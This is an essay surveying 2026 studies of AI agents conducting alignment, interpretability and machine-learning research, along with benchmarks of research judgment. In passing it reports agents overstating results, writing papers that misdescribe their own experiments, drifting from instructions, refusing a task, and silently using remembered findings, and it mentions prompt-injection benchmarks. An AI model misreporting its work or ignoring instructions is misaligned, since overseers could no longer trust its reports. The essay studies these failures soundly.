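In August 2026 Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, reported a test that comes closest to the first sign, that human ideas add nothing when supplied. They asked teams of five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten kinds of unwanted behavior in small open models, including deception, flattery of the user and compliance with disguised harmful requests. For each behavior, the agents tried to raise the scores on three to five benchmarks. The score for a benchmark *b* was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

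$$\text{closed}(b) = \frac{\text{score}_b - \text{baseline}_b}{\text{optimum}_b - \text{baseline}_b}$$

They combined these shares by taking the geometric mean, which is lower than the ordinary average when progress is uneven. Shares of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1 have an ordinary average of 0.47 but a geometric mean of 0.33, and a single benchmark with no improvement makes the combined score zero. Methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities didn't count.

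For all ten behaviors, the top method also improved results on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. However, scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, by around 10 points in half of them. The check on general abilities was too coarse to reject methods that caused such drops.

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas for seven of the behaviors from 28 researchers with at least a year's experience in AI safety. The researchers had up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven behaviors, usually within a working day. The comparison favored the agents, because the researchers couldn't see results and revise their ideas, while the agents' winner was the best of about 150 scored attempts. On three behaviors, no human idea both improved the score and passed the check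 on general abilities.

In the more informative experiment, agents in 30 runs received one of the researchers' ideas. They tested it faithfully, then either built on it or dropped it if something else worked better. In another 30 runs, agents with the same tools and time chose their own direction, and the results were similar. A smaller experiment on disguised harmful requests compared teams with no human idea, teams that shared one, and teams in which each of the five agents had a different one. The teams without human ideas finished slightly ahead, but the difference was within the uncertainty.

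This is a good version of the comparison that the first sign requires, because a computer scored the results and nobody had to find time to review them. It still doesn't show that the agents could do without human ideas, because every team began with a survey of the published research, which four other agents had written with instructions for reproducing each method. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment therefore tests whether one more human idea helps a team that already has many, not whether human ideas help at all. When they removed the survey in one run on flattery, the improvement fell from 29.4% to 20.7%. A single run is weak evidence, but it suggests that human ideas did matter and that the agents got them from papers.

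The additional ideas may also have offered little that was new. For deception, the best human idea and the best agent method both relied on training the model to give the same honest answer with or without pressure. For flattery and power seeking, AI judges rated the originality of the best human ideas at 36 and 41 out of 100, and the agents' winning methods at 39 and 42. If a human idea closely resembles what the agents would have tried anyway, adding it should make little difference.

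Some evidence suggests that the agents quickly moved away from the human ideas. Teams with five different human ideas explored a wider range of methods at first, but this advantage disappeared within about 20 attempts, and all the teams eventually concentrated on one family of methods. That family may have been the best, but the agents may also tend to settle too early. In two further runs, Chen and colleagues rejected any proposal that an AI judge rated too predictable. Scores were as good or better, and in open-ended conversations the new method was much safer on power seeking but worse on flattery. The agents' usual search had evidently missed at least one good method.

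Human directions helped in April but not in August. The newer model may have needed less help. The kind of help may also have mattered, since people spread the agents over several broad areas in April but gave them specific methods in August. The August agents had also read a survey of many approaches, which could have served some of the same purpose as broad directions.

In interpretability, the result may hold for work like Chanin's, where the unit and the score are fixed and the literature is large. It is less likely to hold for designing new units, because the literature doesn't yet describe them. In the August study, 98% of the agents' methods for reducing flattery followed the same published approach, and 95% of those for power seeking were versions of one standard kind of training. The agents only needed to find and combine known methods.

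The study also accepted human ideas only as proposed training methods, which the agents judged by the same benchmarks as everything else. Researchers who thought a benchmark measured the wrong thing could not contribute that idea, although ideas of this kind led the field from features to weight components. The experiment therefore shows that human ideas about method can become redundant once people have chosen the question and the score.

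### How far this kind of improvement extends

Agents can now improve methods in many fields. In *ScientistTwo*, Nam, Yoon and colleagues (2026) gave 107 problems from recent machine-learning papers to a team of agents from Google's cloud division, and the agents beat the published method on 86 of them. The average improvement on those 86 was 25.2%, but a few large gains raised it, and the median was 7.7%. On a subset of the problems, each attempt took two to three days and cost about $3,800.

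This makes it hard to argue that Chanin's benchmark was unusually easy. But Nam and colleagues say their system doesn't yet consistently produce papers with major conceptual breakthroughs, and they want future versions to move beyond "local algorithmic refinements". The system's method partly explains this. Its agents look for limitations in an existing approach, propose fixes, and discard ideas that don't beat that approach within a few rounds of testing. A new kind of unit could easily do worse at first than one that people have been tuning for years.

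### What score could reward a better kind of unit

An agent can reach a better unit by raising a score only if the score rises when the unit improves. SynthSAEBench can't provide such a score, because it builds its data from directions and grades every answer by how well it matches them. An agent that divided weights into components would have nothing to match, and one that abandoned directions would be wrong, since the artificial features really are directions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso present the benchmark only as a minimum test, since an SAE that fails under ideal conditions is unlikely to work on a real model.

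The share of variance explained doesn't depend on directions in the same way, but it can still mislead. The matching pursuit SAEs had the best reconstructions of any design but were poor at finding the true features, so an agent that trusted this score would have preferred them.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest building artificial models based on other assumptions, such as that concepts form curved surfaces instead of straight directions. Researchers could combine several of these models in one test without telling the agent which assumption applies to which, then score its explanations by how well they predict the effects of altering each model. An agent that used directions everywhere would do badly on some of the models, so the score would reward agents for changing their unit when the evidence supported a different one. This would be a useful test of the fourth sign, although every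 correct answer would still be a kind of unit that people had already thought of.

Prediction can still serve as a measure on a real network, but it has an obvious loophole, because a complete copy of the network would predict its behavior perfectly without explaining it. Cao and Yang's condition that a new concept must remove more complexity than its definition adds would close that loophole, as long as the test covered many behaviors.

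Breadth also matters because an agent that works on only one benchmark can find a method that fails elsewhere. Chen and colleagues had agents work on a single benchmark for prompt injection, in which hidden instructions in a document hijack a model. The winning method achieved 70.9% of the possible improvement on that benchmark, but 2.0% and −11.9% on two other prompt-injection benchmarks. An agent with a single score for explanations would probably find something equally narrow. But testing many behaviors of a real model takes time and money, and the agents in these studies succeeded partly because they could get a result in less than an hour.

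Researchers would also have to test the score itself. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) does this for SAEs by comparing normally trained SAEs with deliberately broken ones, which have random weights or shuffled feature directions, and with a perfect one built from the true features of SynthSAEBench. A trustworthy score should be highest for the perfect SAE and lowest for the broken ones. Researchers can make broken versions of any unit, but they can make a perfect version only if they already know the right answer. For a unit that nobody has yet proposed, they could check that nonsense scores low but not that the best explanation would score highest.

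## Agents asked to find the explanation or the idea themselves

Two systems released in the summer of 2026 start from a topic or a puzzling observation and return an explanation of what happens inside a network, whereas an agent that raises a fixed score doesn't have to explain anything. These systems work at level 5, proposing a mechanism in existing terms. Other researchers have tested for the second sign by withholding an idea that people already had and watching whether agents would find it.

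### Belief heads

*Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which four agents take turns. The first proposes a mechanism, the second writes and runs the experiments, and the third checks the data and repeats the result under changed conditions. The fourth uses a review from GPT-5.4 and sends weak work back for revision. In the published case studies, all four agents ran on Claude Opus 4.7, and people chose the topics and the criteria for success.

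People also supplied most of the background. The system draws on a graph of about 13,000 studies of AI mechanisms, sorted by the part studied, the setting and the method. It also uses a database of 43 million papers from 26 fields and a library of 32 methods with code and instructions, including probes, SAEs and ablation (removing a part to see what changes). The graph helps the agents notice combinations that few people have studied, and their hypotheses were less varied without it. But neither the graph nor the library covers a kind of unit that nobody has described.

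One case study was about how models separate facts from beliefs. For example, the 2026 World Cup final took place in New Jersey, but a prompt might say that James believes it was in Los Angeles. The model should answer "New Jersey" when asked where the final really was and "Los Angeles" when asked where James thinks it was. It passes if it gives the right answer a higher probability than the wrong one, so guessing would score 50%.

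To find the parts responsible, Mechanist computed a score for every parameter θ<sub>i</sub>:

$$F_i = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{D}\left(\frac{\partial s}{\partial \theta_i}\right)^2$$

Here *D* is a set of questions and *s* is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right answer. A high score means a small change to the parameter would greatly affect the answer. Mechanist combined these scores within each attention head, left out heads that mattered for ordinary factual questions, and set the output of the remaining top heads to zero. The table shows the results for Pythia-1B, an open model with a billion parameters.

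| Heads removed | Accuracy on reality | Accuracy on beliefs | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.78 | 0.86 | 7.96 |
| One head in layer 4 | 0.71 | 0.34 | 8.05 |
| Three heads in layers 7, 9 and 12 | 0.21 | 1.00 | 8.23 |

Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, barely rose. Removing random heads also changed little. Wang and colleagues call the selected heads "belief heads".

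Some of these numbers would also make sense if the three heads push the model toward stored facts and away from anything the prompt has just asserted, whether it is a person's belief or a misprint on a ticket. In both kinds of question, the prompt has just named Los Angeles. Without the three heads, the model chose the answer named in the prompt on every belief question and on 79% of reality questions. The head in layer 4 is harder to explain without reference to beliefs. If it only copied the name from the prompt, removing it should have improved accuracy on reality questions, where copying gives the wrong answer, but accuracy fell slightly. The comparison with random heads shows that the selected heads matter for the task, but not that their role is specific to beliefs. Replacing "James believes" with "the ticket gives" would quickly test this.

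Whichever description is right, a belief head is an attention head with a newly identified role, not a new kind of unit. Mechanist ranked attention heads, so its answer could only be a set of heads. People did the same kind of work in 2022 when they described induction heads, an important discovery about a unit that came from the network's design. Three heads working together across layers arguably form a part that no engineer defined, but such a group is a small circuit, and researchers were already looking for circuits in 2020.

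In the larger models, Pythia-2.8B and OLMo-7B, Mechanist could account for the reality questions only with a list of the 25 top-ranked heads. Wang and colleagues describe the mechanism as increasingly distributed. When a function is spread over 25 heads, the head may be the wrong part to study, and the library contained alternatives such as SAEs. Mechanist returned the longer list without raising this doubt. Raising it unprompted would have been an early form of the fourth sign.

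Mechanist then used a probe to detect which kind of question a prompt contained and strengthened the matching heads. Accuracy rose by 15.3 percentage points in Pythia-410M, 8.8 in Pythia-1B and 3.5 in Pythia-2.8B, while a hint in the prompt added at most 3.1 points. The largest gain came in Pythia-410M, where the ablations had not isolated clear belief heads, so the gains are useful but don't confirm the explanation.

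It is also unclear how much of the idea came from the system. Wang and colleagues trace the distinction between facts and attributed beliefs to research on theory of mind, the ability to reason about what others believe. They call it "our distinction", which could mean either that the agents retrieved it or that people supplied it.

The agents' skill at experiments is easier to establish. Wang and colleagues gave Mechanist the main claims of 16 recent interpretability papers, without the papers or their code, and asked it to design its own tests. Three human experts rated its experimental design at 83.3% and its execution at 92.2%. Overall, it scored about 9 to 13 points higher than Claude Code. This task is harder than PaperBench because the agent has to work out the method, but the claim it is given still contains the idea.

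### Theories that compete

*Autonomous theory discovery* (2026), from the AI company Imbue, describes Catalyst, a research tool that maintains a population of theories instead of developing just one. Separate agents try to refute each theory, and others repair it, shorten it or write a fundamentally different one. Agents work more on theories with higher scores. To score the theories, Catalyst selects up to ten past experiments, has agents use each theory to predict the results without seeing them, and ranks the predictions. The scores also depend on logical soundness, completeness and length.

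Imbue tested this on a puzzle from a tiny network with two inputs and 500 neurons. Early in training, the neurons' weights all grow in one direction, then split into two directions. The researchers noticed that neurons left the shared direction in distinct groups instead of one by one, and didn't know why. Experiments with Catalyst showed that the groups largely disappeared when each training step used a larger batch of examples. A likely reason is that a ReLU neuron learns only from examples that activate it. In a batch of ten, many neurons respond to exactly the same examples, so the update pushes them the same way.

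The researchers sketched an explanation from this clue and used Catalyst to complete it. They then tested whether Catalyst could find the explanation without their sketch. Given only a description of the puzzle, Gemini 3.5 Flash sometimes started in the right direction, Claude Opus 4.8 almost never made the connection with batches, and no model gave a complete explanation in one attempt. After five rounds of competition between theories, runs with Gemini 3.5 Flash, Opus 4.8 and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6 had all found the right mechanism, but a run with the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 had not.

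The result for Opus 4.8 is the most informative, because the same model almost never found the mechanism without the search but did find it with the search. This is a modest example of the second sign, since the agents recovered an explanation that people had already found and withheld from them. But the test covered only one puzzle, in a network small enough for quick experiments, and Imbue's staff decided by hand which theories had the right mechanism. The best theory from the Sonnet run still contained errors and gaps.

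Imbue states that current agents "struggle with establishing new frameworks, formalisms or abstractions". This deserves some weight, because a company has little reason to exaggerate its own product's faults. The statement also fits the example, in which the explanation consists of neurons, weights and batches. The puzzle's description already mentioned neurons moving in groups, so the agents had the right concepts before they began. Imbue adds that users still need to ask a specific question and that very broad questions seldom produce useful results.

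### Unpublished papers and a withheld training method

Shadow evaluations give agents a longer and less tidy problem. The agents work on the research question of an unpublished paper, and the paper's authors grade the result. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* reports shadow evaluations based on two such papers. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model use and additional money for computing.

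One paper was close to interpretability and was about whether a language model's "persona", its stable pattern of behavior, can be split into separate traits and controlled by changing the weights. The other was about detecting when a model that makes predictions from tables has become unreliable because its data have changed. The authors gave the agents' papers 2 and 1 points out of 6, and both scores meant rejection.

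The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Their first hypotheses impressed the authors, who thought they resembled their own early approaches. These hypotheses arguably showed the second sign, but the agents soon discarded them after small tests on synthetic or hand-picked data. The persona agent had planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on a method after five. The other agent tried six approaches, rejected them all within 14 hours, and spent the remaining days arguing that no approach of this kind could work. One author called this a "proof by example" fallacy.

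The researchers identified five failures in the logs:

- The agents had poor judgment about what a publishable result requires, and treated weak negative findings as contributions.
- They responded to flaws in the design by adding caveats. In fifteen rounds, their own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance, but they didn't rethink the work.
- They reran experiments but never went back and restarted the project.
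- They misjudged their resources, and both runs ended with more than half of the budget for model use unspent.
- They drifted away from instructions about exploration time, outside reviews and page limits.

This matters for the fourth sign, which is dropping a human unit because of evidence. An agent that rejects features after one small experiment might appear to show this sign, but it has only given up too early and would reject good units too.

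The study has clear limits. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. The agents had to submit a paper even if they had found nothing. The study's leaders acknowledge that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. To check whether the software had caused the agents' mistakes, they repeated the second project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own scaffold. It used better data, but spent its $3,000 in just over two days and made most of the same mistakes.

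The researchers disagree about the cause. According to AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay by members of the team, some blame a lack of creativity and others blame "epistemic lock-in", which means getting stuck on an early conclusion. Imbue's result is some evidence for lock-in. Opus 4.8 ran in both studies, and it did much better when Catalyst kept several theories under consideration and regularly required a different one. If lock-in is the main problem, better software could remove much of it. But Catalyst's puzzle was also far easier, so the comparison can't show which explanation is right.

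Even success on the persona question wouldn't have shown that an agent can design a unit, because the authors had already decided what kind of unit to look for. They told the agent to treat personas as positions in a "trait space" and to change weights instead of activations.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI that withheld a method instead of a whole paper. Agents had to invent a training technique as good as Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. The models had not seen the SDPO paper. Despite thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of SDPO's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. For example, if SDPO raised a model's accuracy from 40% to 60%, 15% of that gain would raise it to 43%. The agents overstated these results in their write-ups.

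Fable 5's score may be a poor measure of its inventiveness, because Anthropic deliberately limited the model's abilities in frontier AI research. Two newer models, which already knew of SDPO, did better but still didn't fully solve the task. Knowing the idea was evidently not enough to make it work, so a score based only on the final gain can't show whether the earlier models failed to find the idea or failed to make it work.

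In other trials, too, agents seldom found a new method. In *ResearchGym*, Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) found that a GPT-5 agent beat the supplied baselines in only 1 of 15 attempts. But in one run it surpassed the solution from a paper singled out by a leading conference in 2025. The AI company Prime Intellect cut off its agents' internet access because it suspected they were relying too heavily on other people's proposals. No run produced a fundamentally new method, and the best results used components similar to published ones.

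Most of these tests used models from before the autumn of 2026, and the newest evidence is mixed. In November, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concluded that these abilities are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. The same month, Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026) reported that five models fell short of the target on 25 machine-learning challenges, which gave agents 12 hours to develop their own experiments and measures of success.

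### Many papers, few new questions

In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) let three agents choose their own questions, giving them only a field of computer science and some general advice. The agents produced 117 papers in 13 fields, including interpretability. No paper reached the standard of a leading conference.

An AI reviewer that read only the manuscripts was much more favorable, giving Claude Code's papers an average of 5.45, slightly above the 5.42 for a typical human submission. When Zhang and colleagues let AI reviewers inspect the code and logs, Claude Code's average fell by 0.85 points. The text didn't match what the agent had done in 31% of Claude Code's papers, compared with 77% of Kimi Code's and 5% of Codex's. Codex was more careful but often ran experiments too small to support a conclusion. More computing power didn't help. When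 Codex repeated its work in eight of the fields on much faster hardware, its average score fell from 4.51 to 4.26.

These results are stronger evidence about rigor than about ideas, because the human inspectors deliberately focused on integrity and left the AI reviewers to judge novelty. One of Claude Code's titles, *The Functional Anatomy of Sparse Features in Language Models*, suggests that the agent asked a new question about sparse features, which were already an established unit of analysis. The models, Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5, are also several generations old.

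The ideas in Tang and Yang's large collection of AI ideas stayed close to the papers the systems started from. Only 10.5% contained a research question that was absent from the five starting papers, while 90.4% contained a new method. In engineering and the natural sciences, the systems almost always kept the question and changed the approach.

This is weaker evidence against new units than it seems. Tang and Yang give no matching percentages for human papers, most of which probably also apply new methods to old questions. A new unit might also count as a method in this classification. For example, an idea that kept the question "how does this model handle Portuguese?" but divided the weights instead of the activity would count as a new method applied to an old question. The percentages do suggest that these systems rarely reach level 7, choosing the question that units must serve.

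### What changes when a computer can check the answer

AI did much better in mathematics in 2026. In October, an internal Claude model found the core of an algorithm that solves the logic problem 3-SAT faster than most computer scientists had thought possible. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that the model had no human input. In December, Anthropic posted a five-page paper signed by Claude on the invariant subspace problem, which has been open for decades and asks whether every bounded linear operator on a certain kind of infinite-dimensional space maps some smaller part of the space into itself. The blog *Matemáticas y sus fronteras* describes how the paper proves that the answer is no by constructing a counterexample. AI supplied the decisive construction in both cases, so the failures in open-ended research can't be due to a general inability to invent.

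Different models may explain part of the contrast. The mathematical results came from unreleased models late in the year, while the shadow evaluations used a public model from the summer. But the problems also differ in ways that a better model wouldn't change.

Proof-checking software can confirm that a proof is correct. The agents in the shadow evaluations had good early ideas but lacked the judgment to tell which results to trust. In mathematics, a proof checker can replace much of that judgment. An agent may still abandon a promising approach too early, but it can't pass off a weak result as a proof, and nobody will overlook a correct one. A system that solves a famous problem only once in a thousand attempts is still valuable, because the checker rejects the other 999. If a system writes one excellent interpretability paper in a thousand, people have to read them all to find it.

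People had also stated these problems precisely, in terms that everyone accepted. The new operator is surprising, but it is still an operator in the ordinary sense, so finding it resembles level 5 more than level 6. A long proof may need new concepts, and the checker then confirms that they work in that proof.

A unit of analysis is more like a definition than a theorem. Proof-checking software accepts any consistent definition, even a useless one. Imbue makes a related point about what makes a theory good. Anyone can produce many new theorems, but most are unimportant, and the important ones seem to be those that lead to many further discoveries. No computer can yet check whether a new theorem will lead to them.

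Interpretability has partial substitutes for a proof checker. Mechanist counted a function as located in a set of heads only if removing them cut accuracy by at least 0.30, cut it clearly more than removing random heads did, and left other abilities nearly intact. A computer can apply such a rule thousands of times. But the rule depends on the assumption that heads are the right units to study, and it couldn't distinguish a belief head from a head that favors stored facts.

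### A test with a withheld unit

None of these studies tested whether an agent could find a unit of analysis that had been withheld from it. Such a test is feasible, and the J-space, the proposed unit for what a model can report, is a good example to plan it around. The J-space was proposed in response to the noise that the logit lens returns in early layers. The agent would get the logit lens, an open model and examples of the noise, but not the J-space paper, the word "workspace" or the question of what a model can report.

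The agent's underlying model must not have been trained on text about the unit. Its stated training cutoff is an uncertain guide because developers may add newer text in later training. A unit that became public after the model's release is a safer choice. For the newest models, researchers could ask inventors for an unpublished unit, as in the shadow evaluations.

The graders should agree beforehand on how to classify the answers.

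| The agent's proposal | Classification |
|---|---|
| A learned correction for each layer | An existing remedy, the tuned lens |
| The average effect of each layer on later outputs | The Jacobian lens recovered, level 4 |
| A small set of reportable directions that forms a distinct part of the network, with a test of this claim | The J-space recovered, level 6 |
| Some other kind of part | A possible new unit, which needs its own tests |

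The tuned lens is already in Mechanist's library, so many agents would probably stop there. An agent could also reasonably stop at the Jacobian lens, which repairs the fault. Its inventors went further because they wanted to know what a model can report, so a second group of agents should get that question along with the fault. If only this group found the J-space, choosing the question would have been a large part of the human contribution.

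A third group should get the model and the tools but not be told the fault or the question. Suppose 8 of 20 agents that know the fault recover the Jacobian lens. If 7 of 20 agents in the third group also recover it, the agents probably remembered the idea or would have tried it without being told the fault. If only 1 of 20 does, the evidence of the fault probably helped, since chance alone would produce a gap that large only about 2% of the time.

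Repeated runs are necessary because successes may be rare. An agent that finds the idea in one run out of ten has an 88% chance of finding it at least once in 20 runs. Each shadow evaluation allowed $3,000 for model use, and at that rate 60 runs would cost $180,000. Researchers could save most of this by running only the proposal stage at first, since the agents in the shadow evaluations formed their hypotheses early. Every run needs the same limits on time, model use and computing, and researchers should report all the runs, not just the best.

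Graders should score whether the idea appears anywhere in the agent's log separately from whether the agent developed it into a result. An agent that proposes reportable directions on the first day and drops them on the second can come up with ideas but judges them poorly. The idea's inventors are the best people to write the grading key, but others should apply it, without knowing which group an answer came from. Mixing in proposals by human researchers given the same brief would show how hard the task is.

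The remaining danger is that the answer reaches the agent by some other route.

| Possible leak | Precaution |
|---|---|
| Drafts, talks or discussions from before publication | Search for these and ask a fresh copy of the model to describe the idea in plain words |
| Internal documents of a company that both trained the model and invented the unit | Use another company's model |
| Web pages and software that the agent can download | Provide a frozen copy of both from before the unit appeared |
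| AI reviewing tools that run on newer models | Use reviewers released before the unit appeared |
| Notes and files from earlier runs | Give each run a clean machine and no shared memory |
| A method library that contains the unit | Remove it, along with any code written for it |
| The wording of the brief | Show it to researchers who don't know the unit, and rewrite it if most of them guess the answer |
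| A score that rewards the unit's particular form | Keep the grading key hidden and give no scores during the run |

Asking the model what it knows isn't enough, because Claude has used published findings about a circuit without mentioning that it recognized the task. The group without the fault is a second safeguard, since remembered ideas should appear there too.

Even if the agent clearly succeeded, a person would still have had to notice the fault and decide that it mattered. A harder version would leave out the description of the fault. The agent would receive the logit lens and a few hundred of its outputs, most of them good, and be asked to explain what the model is doing. To succeed, it would have to notice for itself that the tool fails in early layers, work out why, and propose something else.

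## Research judgment: tests, and what laboratories report about who sets direction

Noticing that a tool has a fault and deciding that the fault matters both take research judgment, often called taste, which is skill at choosing problems and experiments and deciding which results to trust. The third sign requires agents to choose questions as well as experts do, and results from two 2026 benchmarks seem to conflict on how close they are. On one, the best model beat expert researchers, while on the other the best model did little better than a coin toss.

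### Choosing experiments for a given problem

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) separates judgment from coding skill by splitting each project between two roles. The Researcher, the model under test, describes experiments in words and reads the results. The Coder, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it on a single GPU and reports back without knowing whether the Researcher is a person or a model. Each project has a budget of 40 hours of GPU time and 120 hours overall.

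The eight tasks come from AI development, and their details are secret so that no model can learn the answers in training. Jaffe and Sherburn published one task that they left out of the test. In that task, the Researcher has to pick 500 million tokens from about 5 billion tokens of raw web text in nine languages, so that a small model trained on them predicts unseen text as well as possible. Every language counts equally, but the pool holds 1.47 billion tokens of Mandarin and only 12 million of Zulu. Someone has to decide how many times to repeat the Zulu pages and what to filter out of the Mandarin ones, and only experiments can show which choices work best.

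Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. At least two attempted each task, with the same Coder and budget but no AI help in designing or interpreting experiments. The best attempt on each task became the baseline. The score is the amount of computing that good judgment saves:

$$M = \frac{C_{expert}(s)}{C_{model}(s)}$$

Here *s* is the final score of whichever did worse, the expert or the model, and *C*(*s*) is the processor time each needed to reach it. For the one that did worse, *C*(*s*) is all the processor time it was allowed. If the expert finishes at some score after the full 40 hours and the model passes that score after 20, *M* is 2. If the model uses its full 40 hours and finishes at a score the expert reached after 10, *M* is 10/40, or 0.25.

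Claude Opus 5.5 reached 2.3, compared with 0.07 for o1 and 0.03 for GPT-4. The 95% interval for Opus 5.5 is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, mainly because results vary so much between tasks, so the model could be barely ahead of the experts or far ahead. It also refused one of the eight tasks, but excluding that task for everyone hardly changed the result. The comparison favors the experts because it sets the model's average across runs against the best human attempt. A run with Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, and a run with an expert cost $9,123, including salary.

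The best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of their final results, regardless of how much computing they use, has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no acceleration. So newer models have improved fastest at reaching a given result sooner, which is useful but different from finding results that nobody else would reach.

The experts were still better at deciding which results to trust. In the strongest human runs, the expert began by measuring how much scores varied by chance and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. Agents working on SAEs and probes also built on lucky results, so this weakness isn't limited to TasteVal.

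### Nobody invented anything

Jaffe and Sherburn also had Fable 5.0 search the literature and sort 540 of the models' final submissions into four classes by originality. "Tuned" submissions followed a known recipe, "composed" ones combined known parts, "modified" ones changed the structure of at least one part, and "invented" ones contained a part that didn't exist in the literature. None of the 540 was "invented", and neither was any of about 1,600 further experiments from the most successful runs, although these included ideas that the models had tried and dropped.

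The human experts didn't invent anything either. Of their submissions, 20% were tuned, 72% composed and 8% modified. With a fixed problem, a reliable score and 40 hours of processor time, combining known parts was evidently sensible. Chanin's trial with SAEs had a similar outcome, since the encoder that Claude adapted from a 2010 paper would count as modified. TasteVal can't show whether models are worse than people at inventing, because it gave neither group much reason to invent anything.

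One variation on the test is closer to interpretability, where researchers seldom have a score that everyone trusts. On four tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring function and told the models only that one existed. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With so few tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The experts could see their scores, so 0.54 understates how the model would compare with people who couldn't. Both models sensibly built their own tests. Opus 5.0 often looked for public data resembling what it guessed the hidden test contained, while Opus 4.5 mostly set aside some of its training data, and scores on that data often predicted the hidden score poorly.

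The work seems harder without a score, but not impossible. However, the models still had the information that a correct measure existed and roughly what it was about. A researcher who doubts that features are the right unit has no hidden score to guess.

### Choosing between proposals

Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, asked models to judge research plans before anyone had carried them out. They started with 93 proposals that people had presented in Anthropic's fellowship program, had Claude Opus 4.6 work out questions that could have prompted each one, and added some of their own. Claude then wrote new proposals in answer to the questions. Experienced AI safety researchers scored these from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

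Before discussion, experts' estimated agreement on which of two proposals was better was only 53%. Discussion and dropping low-confidence judgments raised it to 68%. Baig and colleagues then kept only the 92 pairs whose scores differed by at least two points. They estimate that another researcher would agree with the label on these pairs 77% of the time.

The best model, Fable 5, agreed with the labels on 60% of the 92 pairs. This score may overstate the models' ability. Guessing on 92 pairs gives a standard error of about 5 percentage points, so the best of 20 models guessing independently would typically score about 60%. Baig and colleagues tested nearly 20 models, and almost all scored within two standard errors of chance. Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different questions. When both answered the same question, models seemed to give too much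 weight to how closely each proposal fitted the question. Better prompting or training might fix this.

Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both scored near chance, although they were among the best models on general tests of agents.

Models can also be too generous. *SoundnessBench* (2026) tests, among other things, whether models can recognize unsound proposals, using labels from experts who had read only the proposals. Under an ordinary prompt, the open model LLaMA-3.3-70B recognized all the sound proposals but only 5.4% of the unsound ones, because it approved nearly everything. Under a harsher prompt, it recognized 55.6% of the unsound proposals and 74.4% of the sound ones. The model is old, but such a large change from rewording the prompt is a reason not to treat any single score as a fixed level of judgment.

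### How both results can hold

The two benchmarks tested some of the same models, so stronger models alone don't explain the difference in results. Claude Opus 5 did poorly on TASTE, but at its highest reasoning setting it roughly matched the experts on TasteVal when it could see its score. That comparison covers the four TasteVal tasks that also have a version with the score withheld.

In TasteVal, the problem is fixed and every experiment returns a score. A Researcher with a poor idea uses a few hours of processor time, sees that the score hasn't moved and tries something else. In TASTE, a model has to say which of two plans is better without running either, so it gets no results that could correct a wrong choice. In interpretability, a TasteVal task would provide a sparse autoencoder and a score to raise, and the agent would choose which experiments to run. A TASTE pair might compare a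 proposal to train larger autoencoders with a proposal to divide the weights instead. An agent could be excellent at the first task and unable to do the second.

Another of Jaffe and Sherburn's experiments helps explain why feedback matters so much. They gave models 1,173 descriptions of experiments, each with the earlier experiments and scores from the same run, and asked them to predict the next score. They measured each error as a multiple of the typical change between consecutive scores. Repeating the last score gave an average error of 0.608, and random variation alone would give at least 0.211. The models' average error is about halfway between the two. They are therefore moderately good at predicting the results of small steps in a project they have followed, which is much easier than predicting whether a whole project will be worthwhile.

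The benchmarks also differ in that TasteVal scores models against what happened, while TASTE scores them against what experts preferred. Nobody carried out the TASTE proposals, so a model that disagreed with the experts could in principle have been right. I doubt this explains most of the gap, because Baig and colleagues kept the pairs where experts were confident and rated the two proposals far apart, which is where experts are most likely to be correct.

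But the same filter removes the cases that matter most for judging new units of analysis. A proposal to abandon features would probably have divided interpretability researchers in 2024, so a benchmark built from expert agreement would have dropped it. A model could match experts on every TASTE pair and still be unable to recognize a good idea that most experts dislike.

### Proposing directions instead of judging them

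*IdeaTaste* (2026) comes closer to testing how well agents choose research questions. It gave agents a research area's literature up to the end of 2025, had them write proposals from it, and compared the proposals with the papers the same research community published in 2026. Across more than 90,000 proposals, the agents fell well short of the human community. They were better at finding the directions the community later pursued than at turning those directions into concrete approaches.

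In TasteVal, by contrast, models were good at concrete approaches. Feedback probably explains this difference too. The TasteVal models could run a dozen versions and keep the best, while the IdeaTaste agents had to specify an approach without trying it.

Comparing agents' proposals with a community's later papers has a weakness, because an agent that proposed something better than anything people went on to do would count as having missed. The study partly addresses this problem. Experts who didn't know which proposals were AI-written gave the lowest ratings to AI ideas that matched no human paper, especially on their chance of success, so most of these ideas were apparently weaker. Experts can misjudge unfamiliar ideas too, but these ratings give no sign that people overlooked many good ones.

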